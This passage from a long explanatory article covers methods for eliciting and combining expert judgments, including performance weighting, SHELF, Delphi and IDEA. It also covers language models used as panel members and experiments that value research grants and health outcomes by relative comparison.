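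Cross-validation also doesn't test the exact weights a study uses. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these versions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights.

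Performance weighting also seems to improve best guesses. Cooke and colleagues report a 65% improvement over the average of the experts' medians, meaning that the simple average's errors were typically 1.65 times those of performance weighting. That is a reduction in error of about 39%, and most of it comes from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians, which helps even with equal weights. Compared with the equally weighted linear pool, performance weighting reduced the error by only about 12%, and the test used the same questions that had set the weights.

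A test with more data found a similar advantage on questions not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke report that Eggstaff and colleagues made about 75 million comparisons by splitting the questions from earlier studies in every possible way. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of them. These comparisons reuse the same few hundred questions many times, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

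### The dispute over leaving out one question at a time

Other researchers, whose results Colson and Cooke summarise, found a smaller advantage when they left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the combined estimate on the omitted question. Clemen found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later analysed 40.

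Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have done equally well and get equal weight, so the pooled chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses include one more head than tails. The first expert now gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this pool on the omitted tail. If the omitted toss is heads instead, the pooled chance of heads falls to 32%.

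The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the Classical Model, but the mechanism is similar. Leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. The effect is strongest when the experts have performed about equally well. After eight heads and two tails, by contrast, the first expert would have almost all the weight whichever toss the analyst left out. Leaving out two questions instead of one doesn't remove the problem, so the problem may also have lowered performance weighting's scores in the developers' own tests.

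Colson and Cooke also say that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against the standard software, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from published ones. These are reasons to give the weaker results less weight, but not to ignore them, because the developers' tests also have limitations.

### Too few questions, or questions that are too alike

With ten questions, an average of only half a true value should fall in each of a well-calibrated expert's outer ranges, so one or two true values landing there can change the score a great deal. Bolger and Rowe argue that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

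Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences, but says most panels contain them. In the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions can therefore distinguish between experts like A and B, but they can't justify giving B more than twice C's weight for statistical accuracy, as the formula does.

The formula for statistical accuracy assumes that the questions are independent, so outcomes that share a cause are a problem here too. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. In one study of political violence, experts answered eight questions about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region, so one unforeseen worldwide surge could make an expert wrong on all eight.

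In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. With ten questions, up to 14% of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, compared with 3% when the questions were independent. With 100 closely related questions, up to 68% did, because the formula treats each extra question as new evidence.

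Calleo then estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three real studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The estimate depends on assumptions about how closely the questions were related. In a larger set of 45 studies, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. If the questions in every study carried only half the information the formula assumes, that share would fall to 53%. Many experts would still look poorly calibrated, but the usual score may exaggerate how many.

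### Do some experts really do better?

Even a fair test of experts' past answers is useful only if the best scores weren't due to luck. Under the random expert hypothesis, differences in experts' scores come from chance influences, such as tiredness, distraction or the choice of questions. If this hypothesis is true, B's high score on the calibration questions is no reason to trust B more on the effect of chlorination.

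Cooke and colleagues tested the hypothesis by randomly shuffling answers among the experts on each panel. For a panel of 15 experts answering ten questions, a computer randomly assigns the 15 answers to the first question to 15 imaginary experts, one each. It does the same for each other question, so each imaginary expert has a mixture of different people's answers. The computer then scores this shuffled panel and repeats the process 1,000 times.

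If the real experts differ only by chance, their panel should score much like the scrambled panels. If some are consistently good and others consistently bad, scrambling should lower the average score. Suppose A and B exchanged half their answers and each ended up with true values split 2, 3, 3, 2. Both would have a statistical accuracy of about 0.10, whereas their original scores average about 0.4.

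In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average score was higher than that of most of its scrambled versions. In 20 studies, it was higher than that of 95% of them, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the random expert hypothesis may still be true for about a fifth of the panels, but for the rest the differences between experts seem to be real.

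They also argue that this result refutes the view that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in ability while ten questions measure the differences too roughly to produce useful weights. Related questions could also make luck look like ability. For example, a generally pessimistic expert will seem consistently good if a bad year makes pessimistic answers right on all ten questions. Scrambling uses only the calibration questions, so it can't show whether the experts who did best on them would also be best at judging the target quantity.

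### Tests by other researchers

Most of the evidence for performance weighting comes from Cooke and his collaborators. Independent tests give a more mixed picture.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tested the Classical Model on 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They found that performance weights can improve a panel's estimates but that nobody can be sure of this in advance. In their view, the main benefit is that calibration questions show which pool best describes the uncertainty, even if it is the equally weighted one. Hanea also co-wrote the guide to the Classical Model cited above, so this test isn't wholly independent.

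*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared performance weights with equal weights for forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. For the number of cases, the two did about equally well. For deaths, the result depended on how the researchers handled missing forecasts. With one approach, performance weights improved the combined forecast from computer models but worsened the one from people. With another, the opposite happened. The study tested the weights on real outcomes, but not with a panel that answered a set of calibration questions on a single day.

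Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident by design. The experts answered 20 calibration questions, and Calleo tested the pools on 40 new ones. Without a cutoff, performance weighting had an error score 13% to 19% lower than equal weighting. With the optimised cutoff, the most common form of the method, it did little or no better than equal weighting, even though the experts differed. The optimised pools gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and so lost most of the benefit of averaging.

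The simulation suggests that analysts who use performance weights should consider leaving out the cutoff. Colson and Cooke found that the optimised cutoff raised the combined scores considerably, but they tested it on the same questions used to set the weights, where optimisation is bound to look good.

For the chlorination model, calibration questions would be worth the effort if the analyst could find 15 or more that are varied, unpublished and close to the subject. The analyst could then run the model with equal weights and with weights based on the calibration questions, and see whether the funder's decision changes. If the only available questions are on other subjects, equal weighting is easier to defend.

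### Language models as experts

Researchers have begun to use AI language models as panel members because they are cheap and can answer the same questions many times. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats them as possible replacements for human experts or supplements to them. It also lists weaknesses found in earlier work, including bias towards well-documented subjects, inconsistency between models and the difficulty of checking answers when nobody knows the truth.

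In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) formed panels from five copies of a language model, giving each copy a different professional role, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence specialist. In one test, each panel estimated how often an AI system would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. Using the other systems' average result as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

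The models were worse at describing their uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz did not ask for 90% intervals and warn against reading the ranges that way. Using them as 90% intervals in a probabilistic analysis would make the result look too certain.

Five copies of one model also provide less variety than five people. On a set of questions about ransomware, panel members with different roles but the same underlying model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while members with the same role but different models differed by 4.8 points. After the members saw a summary of each other's reasoning and revised their answers, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A panel of several models would give a better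 idea of the real uncertainty.

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat a well-known elicitation on ice sheets in which human experts had followed the Classical Model's procedure. For 2050 under strong warming, the language models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody yet knows which estimates are right, and the original study may have been in the models' training data. Lorenz and Fritz pooled the answers with equal weights, so they did not test performance weighting.

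Running the language models repeatedly did help to reveal a badly worded question. Their estimates of ransom payments were far below the human experts' because the instructions gave both the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, but the question was about the size of the payment when a victim does pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An analyst could test questions on a language model before putting them to human experts.

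In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) weighted language models by their answers to multiple-choice exam questions, using 20% of the questions to set the weights and 80% to test them. Each model's weight in a subject depends on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. They call the method "Cooke weighting", but it doesn't use Cooke's statistical accuracy or information scores.

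On the harder of two exams, a panel of seven models of varying quality got 87.8% of the answers right with performance weights and 83.8% with equal weights. The best single model got 88.0%. With a panel of three strong models, the gap was only two percentage points. Performance weights helped most when Zheng and Zhang added artificial experts that gave confident but wrong answers about economics. Accuracy in that subject was then 89% with performance weights and 67% with equal weights.

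Unlike most studies of human panels, these tests checked the weights on a large number of new questions. The results support weighting when some panel members are much worse than others and the new questions resemble those used to set the weights. But the effect of a drug after ten years, unlike the answer to an exam question, is not known. Calibration questions for a language model would also need answers that became public only after its training, since otherwise it might score well only because the answers were in its training data.

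## Reaching one answer through discussion

A formula combines the experts' answers as they are, even if one expert has misread the question or hasn't heard of an important trial. Discussion can help experts find such problems before anyone combines their answers, but it can also lead them to agree for bad reasons, such as the most senior person having spoken first. Group procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in whether the group or a formula produces the final distribution.

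### SHELF and the rational impartial observer

SHELF is the most widely used procedure for consensus aggregation. More than half of the 41 clinical-trial publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed used some version of it. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Support Document 26*, describe a version for estimating how many patients will be alive at a future date. For the chlorination example, it would work roughly like this:

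1. The experts read the same summary of the evidence, learn how to express uncertainty and practise on a similar question whose answer the facilitator then reveals.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible reductions in deaths, a median and two quartiles. Nobody sees anyone else's answers until all five numbers are on record.
3. The facilitator shows everyone's answers on one graph. Experts can correct their own, for instance if they misunderstood the task.
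4. The group discusses the largest disagreements.
5. The group agrees on the probabilities that a rational impartial observer would give after hearing the discussion.
6. The analyst fits a curve to those probabilities, and the group checks what the curve implies.

The facilitator chooses which disagreements to discuss by looking for values that one expert considers quite likely and another has ruled out. Suppose expert A's highest plausible reduction is 15% and expert C's median is 18%. C then gives at least a 50% chance to values that A thinks are implausible. The facilitator asks A to defend the limit and C to reply. The discussion may show that A was relying on a trial in an area where most families already boiled their water. Small differences are less worth discussing, because an expert who says 10% can rarely explain why it isn't 13%.

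The rational impartial observer is an imaginary person who has read all the evidence and understood the whole discussion. The observer doesn't favour any expert but may find some arguments better supported than others. Experts A and C have to agree on what the observer would think, but they can keep their own views about chlorine. If neither has persuaded the other, the observer should be less certain than either of them.

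At this stage the facilitator asks for the probabilities of particular ranges, partly so that the experts don't repeat their own quartiles. For example, the facilitator might ask what probability the observer would give to a reduction below 7.5%, the minimum the funder requires. The equally weighted linear pool gave a probability of 34%. If the group decided that A's trial was a poor guide to this district, it might agree on 25%. Later readers can judge that change only if the written record includes the reason for it.

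The final check is meant to catch distributions that are too narrow or too wide. The observer should almost rule out values outside the curve's 1% and 99% quantiles, but not values just outside its 10% and 90% quantiles. The observer is imaginary, so the group cannot check what they believe, and the result still depends on the group and its facilitator.

Oakley and colleagues allow about two hours for training, 15 minutes for each expert to answer privately about one quantity, and an hour for the first discussion. A single target quantity therefore takes each expert more than three hours. Recruiting the experts and finding a date take about three months.

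### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation invented in the 1950s, the experts never meet. They answer a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. The method was originally a way to survey opinion. There is no agreed rule for when to stop, and Soares and colleagues report that researchers asking experts for single values have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus.

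The European Food Safety Authority has adapted Delphi for probability distributions. Its version has a fixed number of rounds, and a formula then combines the experts' final answers. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which three melanoma specialists estimated how many patients with one form of advanced disease would develop certain kinds of metastasis. After the first round, the specialists saw each other's answers and reasons without names and revised their own answers. The analysts then averaged the three distributions.

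Anonymity protects experts from pressure by a particular colleague, but not from the pressure of being outnumbered. Suppose expert C gives a median of 18%, sees that the other two medians are 6% and 10%, and revises the estimate to 14%. C may have learned something from the others' reasons or may just feel uncomfortable as the outlier. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the organiser needs to ask for a reason with each revision.

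In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first make their own estimates, which the facilitator displays without names. They discuss the differences, and then each gives a second estimate privately. They don't have to agree or defend their second answers in front of colleagues. Researchers used IDEA in remote workshops to estimate how likely children with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, were to need hospital admission under each of two treatments. They combined the second-round distributions with equal weight and used the result to plan the size of a trial.

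According to Oakley and colleagues, IDEA usually combines the second answers by averaging the experts' lower, best and upper estimates separately. This is quantile averaging, so any disagreement that remains after the discussion does not widen the result. An analyst who wants the result to reflect that disagreement can instead fit a curve to each expert's second answer and combine the curves with a linear pool.

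### What discussion adds and what it can damage

Discussion lets experts share evidence and question each other's reasoning. Oakley and colleagues have found that, even after training, some experts quickly change their answers once they see their colleagues' answers. In their workshops, experts spend much more time talking to each other than choosing numbers. A survey makes this scrutiny harder, because written reasons tend to be brief and experts may rush through the form. Bojke and colleagues add that discussion can help people who know less about the disease or about probability.

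The main drawback of discussion is that it makes the experts' errors less independent. If three experts' errors are independent and equally large, averaging their estimates typically gives an error 42% smaller than one expert's. But if a confident speaker persuades all three to make the same mistake, averaging removes none of it, and their close agreement makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

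Pressure to agree can also hide disagreement. A group that wants to finish may settle on a distribution that leaves out C's high values, although C still believes them. The model would then understate the uncertainty and could undervalue a new trial. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest that consensus methods may be less suitable for decisions about funding further research.

Junior members may find it hardest to disagree. Oakley and colleagues warn that people with seniority or a strong reputation can dominate a discussion, and that gender bias and cultural differences can discourage others from speaking. They suggest recording private answers before the discussion, warning the experts about this risk during training and having the facilitator make sure that everyone contributes. Comparing the final distribution with the private answers will show whether the group moved all the way to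 a senior expert's original estimate, but not whether that expert had the best evidence. The facilitator can influence the group too, which is one reason SHELF starts with questions that don't suggest any values.

There is little direct evidence on whether revising answers makes them more accurate. Bojke and colleagues tested this in another of their experiments with simulated patients. Participants gave an estimate and then saw a summary of a group's answers, and the researchers randomly varied how much the summary differed from the participant's own answer. They found no evidence that people who revised their estimates differed in accuracy from those who didn't. This casts some doubt on Delphi, but people chose whether to revise, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also saw only a summary, not anyone's arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether discussion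 helps.

### SHELF and formulas with the same experts

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* directly compares discussion with formulas as ways to combine experts' estimates. The researchers knew of no earlier comparison of the two methods' performance when they published it in 2020. Three specialists in motor neurone disease, who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test, each answered ten calibration questions alone by questionnaire. They then met, saw the anonymous answers and used SHELF to agree on a distribution for each question.

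The researchers compared the SHELF distributions with an equally weighted linear pool and with Cooke's Classical Model. For the Classical Model, they set the experts' weights for each question using the other nine questions. They scored each distribution by the squared distance between its median and the true value, and by the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which are both better when the distribution has a high density at the true value.

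| Source of the distributions | Squared error of medians (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 0.64 | 34.9 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 0.50 | 36.3 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 0.51 | 37.3 |
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 0.18 | 48.5 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 0.19 | 45.9 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 0.29 | 40.2 |

SHELF had the best scores for whole distributions, and the Classical Model had the best medians. SHELF's distributions tended to be narrower than those from the formulas. The narrowing seems justified overall on these questions, since SHELF's quadratic score was higher.

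Part of SHELF's advantage may have come from correcting a single mistake. Experts had to answer six of the questions as percentages and the other four as a number of people per 100,000. Expert 1's answers to those four were very different from the other experts', possibly because of the change of scale, and moved closer to them after the discussion. The equally weighted pool still included Expert 1's original answers, which made it very wide.

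The Classical Model dealt with the problem by giving Expert 1 no weight. Without those four questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight of the three, at 45%. Discussion can reveal whether an expert lacks knowledge or misread the units, which isn't clear from a calibration score. On two other questions, the experts realised during the discussion that they hadn't thought enough about the time period. Their medians moved closer to the truth but were still too high.

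The test has several weaknesses besides its small size. The group discussion always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again rather than from hearing colleagues. The experts also gave their first answers without a facilitator, who might have noticed a misread scale in a one-to-one interview, so the test may exaggerate SHELF's advantage over well-run individual elicitation. The squared errors mix percentages with counts per 100,000, so a few questions could dominate that score.

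The experts also estimated five unknown quantities for the trial itself. For three of these, the equally weighted pool had two peaks. In one case it gave high probability to values near 80% and 100% but little to values near 90%. The researchers considered this implausible and preferred SHELF's single peak. Two peaks can be a fair summary if the experts hold rival theories, but here nobody had a reason to think 90% less likely than the values on either side.

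For two of the quantities, the group's answer differed slightly from every individual's. The experts may have combined their knowledge in a way that averaging could not, or they may have talked each other into an error. We would need results from the trial to tell which.

### What guidance for health decisions recommends

Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 guidelines on elicitation and found that the guidelines differed on whether to question experts individually or as a group. In their own York protocol, written for health technology assessment, they prefer individual elicitation followed by an equally weighted linear pool. They argue that discussion can introduce bias, that the search for consensus can remove real differences between experts, and that health agencies often have little time and few available specialists. They also cite their experiment on revising answers, although it is too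 weak to settle the question.

The York protocol allows experts to talk after giving their individual answers. They should have a chance to revise those answers, and the analyst should find out why the answers differ. Bojke and colleagues accept that a group may need to produce the distribution when a technology is very new or when the target quantity is too abstract for an expert to have observed. They also allow unequal weights if the experts come from different disciplines, but doubt that analysts could produce suitable performance scores then.

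Soares and colleagues wrote their 2024 report for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. They compare SHELF, a modified Delphi, the Classical Model, IDEA and the York protocol, but don't prescribe one, because they found little or no evidence to support choosing between them. They do suggest which may suit particular circumstances:

| Circumstances | Suggested approach |
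|---|---|
| A decision is urgent | York protocol |
| Little is known, as with a rare disease | SHELF, or the York protocol with consensus |
| A public health policy needs wide support from experts | Modified Delphi, among others |

These suggestions are based more on practical considerations than on tests of accuracy. For a rare disease, for example, experts who have each seen only a few patients may benefit from pooling their experience, but they may also be harder to bring together.

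In England, NICE prefers structured methods. Oakley and colleagues give more detailed advice on long-term survival in *Technical Support Document 26*, which they wrote for NICE's Decision Support Unit but which is not formal NICE policy. They accept any of the five protocols as a starting point, but recommend Delphi only if a facilitator interviews each expert individually. They advise using at least three experts, compared with at least five in the York protocol, and acknowledge that any exact minimum is hard to justify.

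Some of the people giving this advice helped develop the methods they discuss. Oakley is a co-author of SHELF, and the team's practical advice draws on seven survival exercises that all used it. Soares and Bojke worked on both the York protocol and the ISPOR report. Their experience is useful, but it doesn't provide an independent comparison of the methods.

Companies have been slow to adopt any of these procedures. Oakley and colleagues looked at about 35 cancer submissions to NICE, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found only four that used structured elicitation for survival. They also found six published studies that used it. Five of the six drew on SHELF, but only two reported a distribution for the rational impartial observer, and one consulted a single expert. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes* calls the methods and reporting in this area "not fit for purpose".

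Free materials can reduce the work. SHELF comes with templates, training slides and software for fitting and displaying distributions. The University of York's Structured Expert Elicitation Resources (STEER) include training materials and tools in Excel and the programming language R. With either, the discussion still needs a facilitator who notices when an expert has misunderstood the question.

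For the chlorination panel, a reasonable compromise would be to collect private answers before and after a discussion, then combine the second set in a linear pool. The discussion could reveal that A and C had different districts in mind, and answering privately afterwards would let C keep a high estimate without having to persuade the others. The analyst could run the model with each set of answers to see how much the discussion changed the result. No study described here has tested this combination against SHELF, so the case for it rests on the known weaknesses of the alternatives.

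### Consensus under tight resources in Rwanda

Rwanda's government needed to decide which cancer services its community health insurance should cover. *Cost-effectiveness of cancer interventions in Rwanda* describes how a small team assessed 148 packages of care, made up of basic, core and enhanced care for each of 49 cancers, plus one vaccine. A new cost-effectiveness analysis takes about a year, so the team couldn't do one for each package. It found usable estimates for 39 packages in published studies and asked 12 cancer experts, nominated by the Ministry of Health, to estimate most of the rest.

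The experts worked in small groups with a facilitator and first agreed on a survival rating of under six months, six months to five years, or more than five years. The analysts then gave them the cost per patient and the published estimates for other packages. Each expert scored every package for cost-effectiveness on a four-point scale, the group agreed on a score, and all 12 experts reviewed the full list.

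This produced estimates for 83 packages. The whole assessment, including the literature search, took eight people three to four months of part-time work. Eliciting full distributions would have taken much more work. At the 15 minutes per quantity that Oakley and colleagues allow for private answers, each expert would have spent almost 21 hours on the 83 packages before any discussion began.

The broad categories saved time but discarded a lot of information. A treatment after which patients live seven months received the same effectiveness rating as one after which they live four years. The rating also measured how long patients survive after treatment, not how much longer they survive because of it. A patient with a slow-growing cancer might live more than five years without treatment, so a treatment that did nothing could be rated highly effective.

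The analysts converted each cost-effectiveness score into one of four fixed amounts: $417, $834, $1,668 or $2,502 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The published estimates ranged from $23 to $43,708, and 13 of the 39 were above $2,502, the highest amount a package scored by the experts could be given. In a combined ranking, a scored package that was very poor value could therefore appear better value than one with a published estimate.

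The categories were also too coarse near the funding limit. Recent estimates of what Rwanda's health system can afford range from about $325 to $426 per DALY averted. Every package in the best category received a value of $417, whether the experts thought it cost $50 or $400, so the scores can't show which packages would still be worth funding if the limit were $325.

Some scores also look inconsistent. The experts put enhanced care for anal cancer at $417 but basic and core care at $834 each. The team had defined enhanced care as core care plus expensive additions that bring smaller benefits, so it should normally have been worse value. Showing the experts the three scores side by side might have led them to correct one or explain the difference.

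The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise and may reflect the experts' personal views of what is cost-effective. The experts may also have anchored on the published estimates they saw before scoring. Still, the exercise gave the government a rough ranking when it had no other evidence for many cancers. With the same 12 experts, the team could have used the categories to sort all the packages, then asked each expert privately for a range on the few whose funding was in doubt.

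## Eliciting how much outcomes are worth

A trial could show how many deaths chlorination prevents, but not how much preventing a death is worth. If a funder decides that preventing one death is worth as much as doubling 100 people's incomes for a year, nothing that happens later can show that the right number was 50 or 200.

A relative value estimate is a judgment of how many times as valuable one item is as another. The items may be outcomes, such as a life saved and a doubled income, or whole projects, such as two research grants.

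### Values, facts and mixtures of the two

Two people could agree on every fact about a five-year-old's prospects and still disagree about how many income doublings the child's life is worth, because that is a pure value judgment. But the relative value of two past research grants depends largely on facts, including whether the researchers would have found money elsewhere and whether anyone used their results. An analyst can check some of these facts, but others, such as a grant's effect on the chance of a disaster decades from now, are very hard to check. Values matter too, especially if the grants do different kinds of good.

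It helps to ask about facts and values separately. Suppose one adviser values a training grant at 10 units because she thinks it produced five researchers worth 2 units each. Another values it at 1 unit because he thinks it produced one researcher worth 1 unit. If records show that it produced five, the second adviser's estimate rises to 5 units and the disagreement shrinks from tenfold to twofold.

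### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people for weights directly, for example by having them place each health condition on a scale from 0 (full health) to 100 (death). People tend to rate mild conditions too severely on such scales. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, cite a study of a small cyst that causes mild pain about once a month. People's ratings made it about a twelfth as bad as death.

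People can also divide 100 points among the items. The ratios between items are then always consistent, because an item with 40 points is worth four times as much as one with 10. But if people can only use whole points, they can't express that one item is worth thousands of times as much as another.

With pairwise ratios, people compare items two at a time and say how many times as valuable one is as the other. The answers can express very large differences, but 15 items make 105 possible pairs, so analysts usually ask about only some of them. A person trade-off is a ratio question about groups of patients, such as how many people doctors would have to cure of blindness in one eye to do as much good as curing 10 people of total blindness. An answer of 50 implies that total blindness is five times as bad as blindness in one eye.

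### When the ratios don't fit together

Suppose an adviser says that grant A is twice as valuable as grant B, and that B is 10 times as valuable as grant C. A should then be 20 times as valuable as C, but when the analyst asks the adviser to compare A and C directly, the adviser says A is only 5 times as valuable.

The analyst can reconcile the answers by treating each route from A to C as a separate estimate and taking their geometric mean:

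√(5 × 20) = 10

The ordinary average of 5 and 20 is 12.5. But if the adviser had stated C's value as a fraction of A's, the two estimates would be 1/5 and 1/20. Their average is 1/8, which would make A worth only 8 times as much as C. With the geometric mean, A is worth 10 times as much as C either way, which is why analysts prefer it for ratios.

The result may still contradict one of the adviser's answers. Sempere used this method in 2022 in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, counting only paths on which the value keeps falling or keeps rising. Under that rule, B has only one path to C and stays at 10, so A and B tie, although the adviser said that A was worth twice as much as B. The analyst could instead spread the mismatch evenly over all three answers, which makes A worth 7.9 times C and B worth 6.3 times C. These values are consistent with each other,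 but they change every answer the adviser gave. If the adviser is still available, it is better to point out the mismatch and ask which answer to change.

The geometric mean fails when a grant may have done harm, because some estimates may be negative. Suppose three advisers value a grant at 10, 10 and −1 units. The cube root of their product is about −4.6, so one slightly negative estimate makes the grant look harmful. If they say −10, −10 and 1, the result is about +4.6, although two of the three think the grant did serious harm. If there are two advisers and they say 10 and −10, the square root isn't a real number. The ordinary average works with negative values, but a few very large estimates can dominate it. Asking about benefits and harms separately would at least show where the advisers disagree.

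Inconsistent ratios are common. Baron and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, to compare disabilities. On average, they judged blindness in one eye to be 14% as bad as total blindness, and total blindness to be 17% as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is about 2.4% as bad as being both blind and deaf, but when asked directly, they put it at 11%. As in the example with the three grants, people rated the items as more alike when they compared them directly than their other two judgments implied. Baron and colleagues suggest that anchoring is the cause.

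In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade‐off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) asked students to make person trade-offs between health states. None of the 39 students in the analysis met even a minimum standard of consistency. *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, a study of how the public prioritises patients of different ages, also found very few consistent answers, though averages across people can be more consistent.

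### Sempere's two experiments

Sempere's 2022 experiment involved six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Each spent one or two hours valuing 15 pieces of research, from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair of works shown in an app, they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

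The researchers mostly agreed on the ranking but not on the size of the differences. On average, each researcher's values spanned 7.6 orders of magnitude, which makes the best work about 40 million times as valuable as the worst. One researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and another's 12.6.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One judged a work to be 33 times as valuable as another, but his answers about the works in between implied a ratio of 400. For another pair of works, one series of comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000. Sempere had hoped to use the pooled answers as a unit of research value, so that forecasters could predict how the group would rate new projects. After seeing the results, he wanted better methods first.

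Some of the inconsistency may have come from the task, because the researchers worked quickly and some were unsure whether "value" meant all the good a work did or only the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Personal interest may also have contributed, but the evidence is mixed. One participant valued one of his own posts more highly than the others did, but his estimate for another piece he had written was among the lower ones.

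*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere) covered nine grants, mostly between $100,000 and $1.1 million. About four years after the grants were made, six researchers estimated how much difference each had made. They gave ranges, using two methods. One was the app. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

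In many cases, one person's 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. Such intervals are too narrow even as a description of the person's own opinion, since changing the question moved the answer outside them. Sempere suspects that some participants estimated a grant's expected value, which they might know fairly precisely, when he wanted the range of values it could actually have had.

About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and the participants then privately divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Some found this easier and less painful than comparing pairs. Sempere describes the final estimates as mostly in agreement. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six ranges overlapped. But one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 units, which would overlap with almost anything. Two others, −16 to 54 and 48 to 90, overlapped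 only between 48 and 54.

Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy because participants may have felt pressure to agree during the discussion. He suggests having a separate group value the same grants independently. His briefing also included some of his own opinions, which may have made participants' estimates more alike from the start.

The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours in total. Sempere concluded that relative value estimates are best for smaller decisions. For important ones, he preferred to model each step from the grant to its effects, because critics can then challenge the steps one by one.

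### A survey on AI grantmaking

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a blogger's survey of readers with experience in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Respondents valued different uses of money and talent in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and excluded most of the others for failing a comprehension question. The median respondent valued giving $1 million to a good grantmaker as much as eight extra researchers, which implies a value of $125,000 per researcher.

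A commenter noted that $100,000, the blogger's rounded figure, was already four to five times what it cost to add one person to MATS. But the survey asked about a typical graduate, and the next person admitted may be weaker, so this comparison may overstate the case for expanding the programme. A cost-effectiveness model should use the value of the extra person, not the average.

The respondents' median answers implied that improving the US government's AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as giving a grantmaker $8.1 million. One commenter found this extremely implausible because the government has so much power over AI companies. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size. Others thought that "five percentage points" was too vague to value. Much of this dispute is over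 the factual question of what money can achieve.

Ratios between medians can also mislead. Suppose one person values a think tank at 1 unit and a journalist at 10, a second values them at 4 and 1, and a third at 10 and 4. Both medians are 4, which suggests that the two are equally valuable. But the three people's ratios of think tank to journalist are 0.1, 4 and 2.5, so the median person thinks the think tank is worth 2.5 times as much. To find out how people value one item relative to another, an analyst should calculate each person's ratio before taking the median.

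The blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. A commenter who analysed the answers found that they formed sensible patterns, with separate clusters of support for policy work, public outreach and technical research. This suggests people weren't answering at random, but it doesn't show that their values were right.

### How GiveWell sets its moral weights

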